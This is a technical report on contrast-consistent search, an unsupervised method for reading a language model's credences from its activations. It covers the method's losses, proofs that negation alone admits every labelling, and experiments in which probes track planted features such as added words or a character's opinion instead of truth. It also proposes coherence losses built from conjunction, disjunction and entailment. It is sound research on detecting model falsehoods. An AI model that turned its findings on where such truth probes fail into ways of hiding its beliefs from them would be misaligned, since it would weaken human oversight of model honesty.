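# Logical constraints beyond negation in unsupervised probes for a language model's credences

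## How contrast-consistent search reads a belief from activations

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) uses a language model's activations to work out which statements the model treats as true, without labelled answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) based the method on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. If a quantity inside the model tracks truth, it should be high for one of the two and low for the other, so CCS searches the activations for quantities that behave this way.

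Contrast-consistent search is attractive because it works without labels. Language models often output falsehoods. Training on human writing can teach them common misconceptions, and training on human ratings can teach them errors that the raters miss. A model may still compute something close to truth on the way to its output, and a researcher who could read that quantity directly could use it to check the output. The usual way to build a probe for it requires statements with known truth values, which nobody has for questions that people cannot answer. Contrast-consistent search instead uses logical relations between statements, which hold whether or not anyone knows the answers.

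CCS uses only one of those relations, negation. Statements also combine through "and", "or" and "if", and each connective restricts which beliefs someone can consistently hold. Several researchers have proposed adding those restrictions to the search. Judging the proposal requires a fairly exact understanding of what the original search does.

### Activations, probes and credences

A language model splits its input into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and represents each token as a list of numbers. Each of the model's layers in turn recomputes every token's list. The list for one token at one layer is an activation, which Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) call an embedding in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. In the GPT and LLaMA families, a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. In "The earth is round", the activation for "The" therefore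 carries no information about the shape of the earth, while the activation for "round" can depend on the whole sentence. This is why researchers usually look at the last token.

A probe is a small classifier that takes an activation, rather than the text itself, and returns a number between 0 and 1. In supervised training, a researcher labels statements and adjusts the probe until its outputs match the labels.

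A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, such as 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow. Whether language models have credences is disputed. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann regard the question as largely empirical and assume for the sake of argument that models do have them. Even on that assumption, it takes a further argument to show that the number a trained probe outputs is the model's credence.

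### The procedure on one question

Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, illustrate the method with the question "Are cats mammals?" The researcher first writes out the question with each answer, as "Are cats mammals? Yes." and "Are cats mammals? No." These texts form a contrast pair, $x^+$ and $x^-$, because one asserts that cats are mammals and the other denies it. Any two answers that exclude each other will do. Burns and colleagues used "Positive" and "Negative" for film reviews. They trained on several hundred questions from most of their datasets, but found that the method often does well with far fewer, and sometimes with a single pair.

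The researcher then runs each text through the language model separately and records the last token's activation at a chosen layer, which gives two activations, $\phi^+$ and $\phi^-$. This does not change the model.

One of these activations comes from a text ending in "Yes" and the other from a text ending in "No". One of the texts is also true and the other false, and only this difference is of interest. To remove the difference between "Yes" and "No", Burns and colleagues subtract the mean activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for the "No" activations with their own mean.

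To see why this matters, suppose an activation had just two numbers. The first is 5 after "Yes" and −5 after "No", and the second is 1 for a true text and −1 for a false one. A probe that used only the first number would return nearly 1 for every "Yes" text and nearly 0 for every "No" text. It would respect negation perfectly on every question, regardless of which answer was true. After the subtraction, the first number is 0 everywhere, while the second still distinguishes true texts from false ones, so long as the right answer is sometimes "yes" and sometimes "no". If the right answer were "yes" for every question, the second number would also become 0. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) raises a less extreme, practical version of this concern about CCS, whose design presupposes balanced training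 sets.

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and subtracting a mean removes only a constant shift. Levinstein and Herrmann centred and rescaled activations from LLaMA 30b, then trained small neural networks on them as probes. At two of the three layers they tried, the probes could still distinguish affirmative sentences from negated ones.

Next comes the probe. In its usual linear form it computes

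$$p(\phi) = \sigma(\theta \cdot \phi + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $\theta$ is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation, and $b$ is a constant. The weights pick out a direction in activation space, and the sigmoid $\sigma$ squeezes the position along that direction into the range from 0 to 1. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step to lower a loss. Burns and colleagues ran it ten times for each probe and kept the run with the lowest loss, again without labels.

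Suppose the finished probe returns $p^+ = 0.9$ for "Yes" and $p^- = 0.2$ for "No". The first number is a direct reading of how far the answer is yes. The second gives an indirect reading, $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$. The two need not agree exactly, because training only encourages agreement, so CCS averages them:

$$\tilde{p} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(p^+ + 1 - p^-\right) = 0.85.$$

The verdict is "yes" when the average of $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$ is above one half. Fry and colleagues observe that this happens exactly when $p^+$ exceeds $p^-$ and, because the sigmoid is an increasing function, exactly when $\theta \cdot (\phi^+ - \phi^-)$ is positive. The verdict therefore depends only on the difference between the two activations.

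### The two losses

For each pair, the training objective adds two penalties, and it averages the sum over all pairs:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left(p^+ + p^- - 1\right)^2, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\left(p^+, p^-\right)^2.$$

The consistency loss grows as the two outputs depart from a sum of one. The confidence loss is the square of the smaller output. For three possible pairs of outputs the figures are:

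| Output for "Yes" | Output for "No" | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The middle row shows why the method needs a second loss. A probe that returned 0.5 for every text would have a consistency loss of zero, and the confidence loss penalizes that solution. The confidence loss would not be enough by itself either, since a probe that returned 0 for every text would bring it to zero.

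Burns and colleagues also interpret the confidence loss as enforcing the law of excluded middle, that every statement is either true or false. This seems wrong for credences. Someone who gives 0.5 to heads and 0.5 to tails still fully accepts that the coin will land one way or the other. The law requires a credence of 1 in "heads or not heads" but doesn't constrain the credence in "heads". A model can therefore be unsure without breaking any rule of logic, yet the confidence loss penalises a probe for reporting that uncertainty.

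Levinstein and Herrmann conclude in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a short version of their paper, that training pushes the probe's outputs towards 0 and 1, whatever the model's own degree of belief. For example, outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 sum to one and give a total loss of 0.16, but moving them to 0.99 and 0.01 cuts the loss to 0.0001. This pressure can even make the outputs less consistent. With $p^+$ held at 0.9, the total loss is lowest when $p^-$ is 0.05, although the pair would sum to one only if $p^-$ were 0.1.

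Strictly proper scoring rules are losses that avoid this, because a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting their actual credence. Squared distance from the truth is one such rule. A person with credence 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 for reporting 0.6 and about 0.39 for reporting 0.99. But computing squared distance from the truth requires labels, and CCS is designed to work without them. At best, then, its outputs sort statements into those the model accepts and those it rejects.

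Fry and colleagues trained CCS on BoolQ, a set of yes-no questions, using activations from two parts of a model called UnifiedQA: the encoder, which processes the question, and the decoder, which produces the answer. The CCS outputs looked much more confident with encoder activations, but they were only 52% accurate, compared with 98% for the decoder. Fry and colleagues recommend that people stop describing the outputs as probabilities.

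The confidence loss also does more than rule out the solution where every output is 0.5. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained probes on Llama-2-7b with one loss removed at a time, using five datasets where CCS normally does well. Their symmetric version of the confidence loss also counts an output near 1 as confident. Average accuracy ranged from 81% to 100% with only the confidence loss, and from 60% to 70% with only the consistency loss. The consistency loss alone still did poorly when they blocked the all-0.5 solution by other means, such as fixing the length of $\theta$.

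They explain that a direction along which activations hardly vary passes the consistency test automatically, because both outputs sit near 0.5 and sum to about one. The confidence loss steers the search towards directions with a lot of variation, and in data made of contrast pairs, the contrast itself is often among the largest sources of variation. This gives the search a persistent bias towards whatever varies most in the activations, which may or may not be truth.

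The objective also doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". A probe that returns 0.99 for every truth and 0.01 for every falsehood has the same loss as one that does the reverse. In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues scored both labellings and kept the better one, and they noted that conjunctions could in principle determine the orientation without labels. Later researchers have mostly used labels for this step. Canavan and colleagues choose the orientation with the higher AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false model outputs, trains CCS with the original two losses and uses labels only to orient the score.

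### The results of 2022

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets, including ones on the sentiment of reviews, the topics of news articles, inference between sentences and common-sense reasoning. They compared it with zero-shot prompting, which gives the model a question and takes the answer to which the model assigns the higher probability. A calibrated version of this baseline shifted the threshold so that the two answers came out equally often. They used logistic regression, a supervised probe trained on the correct labels, as a ceiling.

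CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for calibrated zero-shot prompting and 83.7% for logistic regression. These averages exclude one of the six models, T0, whose training had included nine of the ten datasets. CCS accuracy ranged from 82.1% on UnifiedQA to 61.7% on GPT-J, the one decoder-only model of the six. It varied about half as much across prompt wordings as zero-shot accuracy did.

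It was surprising at the time that an unlabelled search could do this, but it is less clear how much the logical constraint contributed. Burns and colleagues got 70.1% from a simpler method with no consistency loss, which takes the differences between paired activations and finds the direction along which they vary most. Fry and colleagues, using five datasets and a partly different set of models, measured about 71% for CCS and about 64% for random directions. They concluded that the contrast pairs drive the success and that the exact form of the loss matters little. On that view, negation matters mainly when constructing the data, where it guarantees that one member of each pair is true and the other false.

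Later results have been mixed. Schouten and Bloem found accuracies of at least 99% on simple statements about cities, but results on a set of sentence-inference problems varied widely with the random starting weights. Canavan and colleagues tested CCS and a range of other methods on data with distracting features, imbalanced training sets, or questions without a definite answer, and no method did reliably well on any of the three.

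### Coherence, and what negation leaves out

Burns and colleagues listed "adding additional consistency constraints" among the improvements for future work. The available constraints come from probability theory.

A set of credences is coherent when it obeys the axioms of probability: no credence is negative, a statement that is certain to be true has credence 1, and when two statements cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other holds is the sum of their separate credences. CCS uses a rule that follows from these axioms, which is that the credences of a statement and its negation sum to 1. For example, "cats are mammals" and "cats are not mammals" cannot both be true, so the credence that one or the other holds is the sum of their credences. One or the other is certain to hold, so that sum is 1.

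The same axioms also imply that a conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts, and a disjunction can't be less probable than either. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. The negation rule enforces none of these constraints. For example, a probe could return 0.7 for "it will rain", 0.6 for "it will be windy" and 0.8 for "it will rain and be windy", with 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2 for their negations. Every pair sums to one, so the consistency loss is zero, but the probe gives "it will rain and be windy" a higher probability than "it will rain", which is incoherent.

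More constraints could be added, and a probe that met them would be closer to something we could call a set of beliefs, but Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that it would be close enough. In *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* they argue that checking a probe against all the axioms would rule out some of the properties it might pick up instead of truth, but would still "not come close to isolating truth", because a property such as being true and commonly believed also separates every statement from its denial.

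## What the negation constraint leaves open

"True and commonly believed" is an admissible feature, meaning a property of statements that a probe could report while meeting every constraint on it. When negation is the only constraint, a huge number of features are admissible. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that for every possible way of answering a set of yes-or-no questions, some probe gives exactly those answers and has a CCS loss of zero.

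### Any set of answers has a zero-loss probe

The proof takes only a few lines. Pick an answer $h(q)$ for each question $q$, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Any rule will do, including a coin toss. Now define a probe that returns $h(q)$ for the text ending in "Yes" and $1 - h(q)$ for the text ending in "No". Its losses on each pair are

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left(h + (1 - h) - 1\right)^2 = 0, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min(h,\ 1 - h)^2 = 0.$$

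The second is zero because either $h$ or $1-h$ is always 0. The averaged output is $\tfrac{1}{2}\left(h + 1 - (1 - h)\right) = h$, so the probe outputs the answers we picked.

The loss is zero exactly when the smaller output in each pair is 0 and the two outputs sum to 1, so every pair gets either (1, 0) or (0, 1). With $n$ questions, this allows $2^n$ labellings, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 300 questions. The correct labelling is one of these, and the loss does not distinguish it from the others.

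Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't help, because the negation constraint relates a statement only to its own denial. The answer to one question doesn't restrict the answer to another, so each new pair can be labelled either way, which doubles the number of labellings the constraint allows.

### Flipping a trained probe

Real probes never reach a loss of exactly zero, since a sigmoid's output is strictly between 0 and 1. Farquhar and colleagues' second theorem covers probes with any loss. Its construction takes a trained probe and some unrelated feature of the questions, such as whether they mention an animal, and replaces each of the probe's two outputs $p$ with $1 - p$ wherever the feature is present.

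A pair with outputs 0.9 and 0.2 then becomes 0.1 and 0.8. The sum changes from 1.1 to 0.9, which is equally far from 1, so the consistency loss stays at 0.01. The average that determines the verdict falls from 0.85 to 0.15, so the answer changes from "yes" to "no".

The original confidence loss does change, from 0.04 to 0.01, because it is low only when at least one output is near 0. Farquhar and colleagues consider this an unmotivated quirk. If a probe had to return the same number for every text, the original total loss would be lowest at 0.4. They therefore use a symmetric version, the square of the smallest of $p^+$, $p^-$, $1 - p^+$ and $1 - p^-$. Flipping only rearranges those four numbers, so the total loss stays the same.

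For any labelling of the questions, flipping the trained probe's answers wherever they disagree with that labelling gives a probe that matches it and has the same loss. A low loss therefore can't show that a probe has found truth.

### What a linear probe can fit

These theorems are about probes that can return any number for any text, but CCS usually trains linear probes. Farquhar and colleagues say they haven't shown that a linear probe could express an arbitrary labelling, or that training would lead it to learn one.

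On the training data, though, linearity may rule out very little. A linear probe has thousands of weights, while 300 pairs supply only 600 activations. Unless those activations have exact linear relations beyond the ones that subtracting the means creates, some set of weights will fit almost any labelling of the pairs, pushing the probe's output for each activation towards 0 or 1 as the labelling requires. Subtracting the means excludes only two of the $2^{300}$ labellings, the one that answers "yes" to everything and the one that answers "no" to everything.

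A probe that has only memorised a labelling will generally fail on new questions. To do well on those, it needs a direction in activation space that systematically tracks some feature and puts the two members of each pair on opposite sides. The number of features with such a direction depends on the model and the prompts, and no theorem determines it. Burns and colleagues hoped there would be few, but Farquhar and colleagues expect many, since a model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe.

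### Random words and Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding features to prompts and checking whether unsupervised probes picked them up. They used three models: T5-11B, a version of it trained to follow instructions, and Chinchilla-70B. Besides CCS, they tried k-means clustering and Burns and colleagues' simpler method, which applies principal component analysis (PCA) to the paired differences. They trained probes for each method from 50 random starting points.

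In one experiment, each film review appeared in a pair of prompts, one ending by calling its sentiment "positive" and the other "negative". Both prompts in a pair also contained the same added word, which was "Banana" for a random half of the pairs and "Shed" for the rest. On Chinchilla, the accuracy of all the unsupervised methods at classifying sentiment fell to 50%. PCA and k-means mostly separated the prompts by the added word instead. CCS results depended on the starting weights, but many of its probes identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

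A commenter on the authors' forum post objected that this shouldn't be possible. Both texts in a pair end in the same word, so a probe that detects "Banana" returns the same output for both. The outputs sum to 2 or 0, and the consistency loss is 1, which is as bad as it can be. In the reply, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues explained that the probe had learned a combination of the word and the label:

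| End of the text | Probe for the word alone | Probe for the combination |
|---|---|---|
| "positive", Banana | 1 | 1 |
| "negative", Banana | 1 | 0 |
| "positive", Shed | 0 | 0 |
| "negative", Shed | 0 | 1 |

Each pair in the last column sums to one, so the loss is zero. Averaging $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$ gives 1 for every "Banana" question and 0 for every "Shed" question. The probe's answer to a question therefore depends only on the word, although its output on a single text also depends on which text of the pair it is.

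The probe that CCS is meant to find has the same form. A text is true if the review is favourable and the label is "positive", or if the review is unfavourable and the label is "negative". Replacing "favourable" with "Banana" gives the rival probe. Subtracting the means doesn't remove the combination either, because among the texts labelled "positive" it is 1 for half and 0 for the other half.

The reply works only if the model's activations already contain a direction for this combination (an "exclusive or", or XOR), because a linear probe can't compute it from separate directions for the word and the label. The authors said they had seen this in visualisations, which they left out of the paper. The commenter found it very surprising as a general claim about language models. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) later cited evidence from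 Sam Marks that models do represent XORs of unrelated features.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested a more natural change to the prompts than ending them with "Banana". They described a character called Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and added either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. On Chinchilla, the unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion well but the sentiment of the review poorly. For the instruction-trained model, the result was similarly clear only when the prompt emphatically repeated her view several times.

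According to the paper, the probe may only detect whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word at the end of the text. This is a simpler explanation than a representation of Alice's beliefs, because it involves only an XOR of two words, much like the one in the banana experiment, and requires no model of Alice.

A third experiment made simple word-matching less likely. The task was to choose the topic of a passage. The prompt explained that Alice, an anti-capitalist, always avoids answering "company", but did not give her answer to the final question. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted Alice's wrong answer on passages about companies, while performing well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct topic. Laurito and colleagues could not replicate the effect on three other models, where CCS remained accurate.

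The researchers also looked for cases where CCS clearly recovered the mistaken beliefs associated with a political stance, but mostly got inconsistent probes with low accuracy. Most of the researchers still gave a 90–95% probability that CCS can find other people's beliefs. The evidence that CCS finds features other than truth is much stronger than the evidence that those features are beliefs.

### Rivals that nobody planted

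CCS can also fail to find truth when nobody has added a distraction. Levinstein and Herrmann trained CCS probes on LLaMA 30b using plain sentences and their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". In *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, they report that the probes consistently reached a low loss across a variety of methods and settings, but accuracy ranged from 50% to 57%. CCS is scored with whichever orientation does better, so 50% is the lowest possible accuracy.

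They don't identify what the probes found instead. Part of the answer may be that there was nothing systematic to find. One of their two sets of negations had only 550 sentences, so the probes could easily have fit an arbitrary labelling.

Schouten and Bloem were more successful at identifying a rival, using a version of CCS that returns a ranked list of directions. Directions with little variation pass the consistency test automatically, so the researchers look for directions along which the two members of a pair cancel out relative to how much the activations vary.

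To see how their method works, let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the positions of the two members of pair $i$ along some direction, after subtracting the means. The sum $a_i + b_i$ should vary much less than the positions themselves. One way to measure this is to subtract the second variation from the first:

$$\sum_i (a_i + b_i)^2 - \sum_i \left(a_i^2 + b_i^2\right) = 2\sum_i a_i b_i.$$

The best direction makes this as negative as possible. A pair at 3 and −3 contributes −18, a pair at 0.1 and −0.1 only −0.02, and a pair at 3 and 3 +18. So the measure is lowest when the two values in each pair are far apart on opposite sides of zero.

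Finding the best direction is an eigenproblem, a standard problem in linear algebra that can be solved exactly, without random starting weights. The solution also gives a second-best direction at right angles to the first, then a third, and so on, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly pairs oppose each other along it. Schouten and Bloem found that the method matches CCS almost exactly on datasets where CCS is reliable. Where CCS depends on its starting weights, the new method's results usually fall between CCS's best and worst.

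The eigenvalues help explain that unreliability. On a set of Amazon reviews, one direction's eigenvalue clearly stood out from the rest. On datasets where CCS was erratic, several directions had similar eigenvalues, which suggests that the contrast pairs differed in more than one way.

One of those datasets was COPA, which tests common-sense reasoning about causes and effects. A typical question asks whether a bar closed because it was crowded or because it was 3 AM. On the final answer token, CCS had a median accuracy of 55% over 30 runs, and its best run reached 68%. Schouten and Bloem looked at the examples with the most extreme values along the leading direction and found that this direction tracked sentiment. For the premise that a host served dinner to his guests, "His guests went hungry" scored 3.2 and "His guests were gracious" scored −2.3. The second direction predicted the right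 answer with 70% accuracy.

Sentiment is admissible here because one option is often nicer than the other, so sentiment separates the pair as truth does. The result suggests that the model represented something about the right answer, and that CCS usually missed it because sentiment was more prominent. But the 70% figure comes from checking the second direction against labels. Without labels, a researcher would need some other way to choose between the two plausible directions.

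More recent tests have found the same problem with newer models. In the blog post *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) describe adding differences in punctuation, tense and sycophancy to solutions of maths problems. These differences were uncorrelated with whether the solutions were correct, but the most prominent of them made the methods less accurate. On a dataset of political claims, most methods picked up political leaning even though the prompt was clearly a question about something else.

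### Changing the activations instead of the constraint

One response is to remove distracting features from the activations before training the probe, which Laurito and colleagues do with cluster normalisation. They average the two activations in each pair and group similar averages together. As before, they subtract a separate mean for each of the two kinds of text, such as those ending in "positive" and "negative", but now they do this within each group.

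In the banana experiment, the groups should separate "Banana" pairs from "Shed" pairs. Within the "Banana" group, the troublesome combination is 1 for every text labelled "positive" and 0 for every text labelled "negative", so subtracting each label's mean removes it. Truth should survive because the groups should not depend on which member of a pair is true. Each pair has one true and one false member, and averaging them cancels the difference.

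Laurito and colleagues tested this on Mistral-7B with film reviews, using random words and then Alice's opinion as distractions. The average accuracies were:

| Method | Random words | Alice's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53% | 56% |
| CCS with cluster normalisation | 77% | 77% |
| PCA on paired differences | 51% | 68% |
| PCA with cluster normalisation | 81% | 69% |
| Supervised probe | 94% | 85% |

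This is a real improvement, but it still falls short of the supervised probe. The Alice results also differ from those of Farquhar and colleagues. On Mistral, most ordinary CCS probes failed to find the sentiment of the review, but only a few predicted Alice's opinion. Probes on the other models predicted her opinion more often, though still less often than in the earlier study.

Cluster normalisation does not change the loss, so all $2^n$ labellings still have zero-loss probes. It changes which features a linear probe can easily find. The method works best on distracting features that both members of a pair share and that are prominent enough to form clusters. It should do little about a feature like sentiment in COPA, which differs within the pair in the same way as truth.

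The method could also remove truth itself. Both members of a pair contain the same review, so their average could still carry information about whether the review is favourable. If the groups separated favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, all texts with the same label in a group would have the same truth value, and the method would subtract it. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the average contains no information about the answer. They say this seems to hold in practice but may need more investigation.

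Cluster normalisation also didn't make CCS less sensitive to the prompt. On a set of true and false claims, CCS averaged 66% accuracy with a plain prompt and 76% with one that presented the answers as those of a careful professor. With cluster normalisation, it averaged 65% and 76%.

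## Conjunction, disjunction and implication written as probe losses

The loss can permit fewer labellings only if it includes constraints that link different questions, and compound statements provide such constraints. "It will rain and be windy" can't be true unless "it will rain" is true, so a credence in one restricts the credence in the other.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, treat coherence as a condition for counting something as a belief. A method that measures a model's belief in "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" should also work on the two joined by "and", and the measured credences should at least roughly obey the axioms of probability. Unless a source is named, the derivations, losses and worked figures below are this report's own, worked out from those axioms.

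### From the axioms to the constraints

$p(A)$ is the credence that a probe gives to a statement $A$. The running example is the earlier weather forecast, where $A$ is "it will rain", with $p(A) = 0.7$, and $B$ is "it will be windy", with $p(B) = 0.6$. The analysis treats both statements as atomic, meaning that they have no logical parts. $\land$, $\lor$ and $\neg$ stand for "and", "or" and "not".

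Two statements $A$ and $A'$ are logically equivalent if they are true in exactly the same circumstances. Exactly one of $A$ and $\neg A'$ is then true, so their credences sum to 1. The credences of $A'$ and $\neg A'$ also sum to 1, so $p(A) = p(A')$. For example, "it will rain and be windy" must get the same credence as "it will be windy and rain". Herrmann and Levinstein also want equal credences for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", which are equivalent because of what "left" and "right" mean.

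A statement $A$ entails $B$ if $A$ can't be true without $B$ being true. Then $A$ and $\neg B$ can't both be true, so $p(A) + p(\neg B)$ is the credence that one of them is true, which is at most 1. Since $p(\neg B) = 1 - p(B)$, this gives $p(A) \le p(B)$. For example, if the credence in "it will rain" is 0.7, the credence in "it will rain heavily" can be at most 0.7, because heavy rain is rain.

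For conjunctions, note that if it rains, it will either be windy as well or not. These two cases exclude each other and together cover all the ways it could rain, so

$$p(A \land B) + p(A \land \neg B) = p(A).$$

Call this the split rule. Similarly, "it will rain or be windy" is true exactly when it is windy, or when it rains without wind. Its credence is therefore $p(B) + p(A \land \neg B)$. Replacing the second term using the split rule gives the sum rule:

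$$p(A \land B) + p(A \lor B) = p(A) + p(B).$$

The bounds follow because credences lie between 0 and 1. In the split rule, $p(A \land \neg B)$ can't be negative, so the conjunction can't exceed $p(A)$, and by the same argument it can't exceed $p(B)$. In the sum rule, the disjunction can't exceed 1, so the conjunction is at least $p(A) + p(B) - 1$. Altogether,

$$\max(0,\ p(A)+p(B)-1)\ \le\ p(A \land B)\ \le\ \min(p(A), p(B)),$$

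$$\max(p(A), p(B))\ \le\ p(A \lor B)\ \le\ \min(1,\ p(A)+p(B)).$$

In the example, the conjunction can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6 and the disjunction anywhere from 0.7 to 1.

There is another way to see this, which makes it easier to check whether a whole set of credences is coherent. Snow (1991), in *Compressed Constraints in Probabilistic Logic and Their Revision*, describes a system from 1986 in which Nilsson listed every consistent pattern of true and false, called a possible world, and gave each one a probability. The credence of a sentence is the total probability of the worlds where it is true. Two atomic statements give four worlds, and once $p(A)$ and $p(B)$ are fixed, only one number is left to choose:

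| World | Probability | Lowest conjunction | Middle case | Highest conjunction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain and wind | $c$ | 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.6 |
| Rain, no wind | $0.7 - c$ | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.1 |
| Wind, no rain | $0.6 - c$ | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Neither | $c - 0.3$ | 0 | 0.12 | 0.3 |

The last row would be negative if $c$ were below 0.3, and the third row would be negative if $c$ were above 0.6. Every value from 0.3 to 0.6 describes a possible state of belief.

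### The losses

CCS penalises the squared departure from its negation rule, and the other equalities can have the same kind of loss:

$$L_{\text{equiv}} = \left(p(A) - p(A')\right)^2$$

$$L_{\text{split}} = \left(p(A \land B) + p(A \land \neg B) - p(A)\right)^2$$

$$L_{\text{sum}} = \left(p(A \land B) + p(A \lor B) - p(A) - p(B)\right)^2$$

An inequality needs a one-sided penalty, which is zero as long as the inequality holds and grows once it fails:

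$$L_{\text{entail}} = \max\left(0,\ p(A) - p(B)\right)^2$$

$$L_{\text{and}} = \max\left(0,\ p(A \land B) - \min(p(A), p(B))\right)^2 + \max\left(0,\ p(A)+p(B)-1-p(A \land B)\right)^2$$

$$L_{\text{or}} = \max\left(0,\ \max(p(A), p(B)) - p(A \lor B)\right)^2 + \max\left(0,\ p(A \lor B) - p(A) - p(B)\right)^2$$

The disjunction's upper limit of 1 needs no term, since a sigmoid never exceeds it.

The incoherent probe described earlier gave 0.8 to "it will rain and be windy". That is 0.2 above the upper bound of 0.6, so $L_{\text{and}}$ is 0.04, even though the negation loss is zero. Suppose the probe instead gave 0.5 to the conjunction and 0.9 to the disjunction. Each number is within its bounds, so losses that check only the bounds would be zero. But the two numbers sum to 1.4 instead of the 1.3 required by the sum rule, so $L_{\text{sum}}$ is 0.01.

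In training, the researcher would write out the compounds of each pair of atomic statements, run every sentence through the language model, apply the same weights $\theta$ and constant $b$ to all the activations, and add these penalties to the original ones. This still requires no truth values, but the sentences must actually stand in the intended logical relations, which takes some care in natural language. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) builds such sets automatically from forecasting questions. It uses one language model call to score how relevant the questions are to each other, which avoids bizarre combinations such as SpaceX's valuation and Sri Lanka's rice harvest. Another call rejects sets that fail to fit the intended relation, for example because the supposed negation of a question isn't its negation.

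Their checks include all the rules above except the split rule, plus the step that led to the sum rule as a separate check. But they score violations by the profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading against the inconsistent forecasts. One of their complaints about simpler measures also applies to squared error. Credences of 0.5 and 0.6 for a statement and its negation miss a sum of one by 0.1, and so do 0.89 and 0.01, so squared error gives 0.01 for both pairs. Their formula gives about 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second, because a credence of 0.01 corresponds to odds of 99 to 1, and a forecaster who is wrong at such odds loses a lot of money.

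For entailment, *LOGICOL* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a one-sided penalty on the difference between the logarithms of the two scores. The penalty was used to train a document search system, where any document relevant to "A and B" should also be relevant to "A". The difference in logarithms depends only on the ratio of the scores. If $A$ entails $B$ but $A$ gets 0.02 and $B$ gets 0.01, the squared penalty is only 0.0001, whereas the difference in logarithms is 0.69, the same as for 0.8 and 0.4. The *LOGICOL* penalty also includes a margin, so it can be positive even when the two scores are equal. That would be wrong for credences, because equivalent statements entail each other and must be allowed to have equal credences.

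Some of these losses are redundant in theory. If the split rule holds for both $A$ and $B$, and the sum rule holds, the bounds follow. A researcher might therefore include only the equalities, but might need the bounds if the data contain no sentences of the form "A and not B". A trained probe satisfies its constraints only approximately, though, and satisfying some of them may not help much with the rest. Paleka and colleagues found this with a forecaster that adjusts a language model's answers to related questions to make them consistent. It became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment but not on other checks. Its forecasts didn't become more accurate, even though more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate among those they compared.

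Constraints on pairs aren't enough for larger sets of statements either. Suppose three statements each get 0.5 and each of the three pairwise conjunctions gets 0. Every pair is coherent, since two credences of 0.5 allow a conjunction of 0. But if no two of the statements can be true together, the credence that one of them is true would have to be $0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5$. Ruling this out requires a constraint on all three at once. To check full coherence, we have to check whether any assignment of probabilities to worlds fits the credences, and as Snow points out, ten sentences can produce a thousand worlds.

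*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) gives an example of this kind of error. It tested Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with probabilities instead of text, on 160 items. Each item had exactly one correct label out of three, and Jev was asked about each label separately. The sum of its probabilities for a label and its negation differed from one by 0.064 on average, which is fairly good. But its probabilities for the three labels averaged 0.38 each, for a total of 1.14 instead of one. Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, did much worse on negation. Using its probabilities for "yes" as the next token, the sum for a label and its negation was off by 0.293, and in 196 of 480 pairs the model rejected both the statement and its negation.

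These are answers to questions rather than probe outputs, but they raise a difficulty for the approach. If a model's internal credences are also incoherent, a probe trained to be perfectly coherent will misreport them. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that coherence comes in degrees, as it does in people, and regard a more coherent representation as more belief-like, other things being equal. That is a reason to use soft penalties. It also means that a researcher can't tell from the loss alone whether any remaining incoherence comes from the probe or the model.

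### Why multiplication is not a coherence constraint

The list omits an obvious candidate, setting the credence of a conjunction to the product of its parts' credences, here $0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.42$. This value, the middle case in the table of worlds, is coherent, but so is every other value from 0.3 to 0.6.

Multiplying the credences is correct only if the two statements are independent, meaning that learning whether one is true wouldn't change the credence in the other. The rule that always holds multiplies $p(A)$ by the credence in $B$ given $A$. If storms tend to bring both rain and wind, the conjunction should get more than 0.42. A loss that penalised departures from the product would therefore penalise credences that correctly reflect this correlation.

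The product rule fails most clearly when the two parts are the same. If a probe gives "it will rain" a credence of 0.7, it should give "it will rain and it will rain" 0.7 too, because the sentences are equivalent, but the product is 0.49. Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares, so a probe could satisfy both the product rule and the equivalence rule on such sentences only by being certain that they are true or false.

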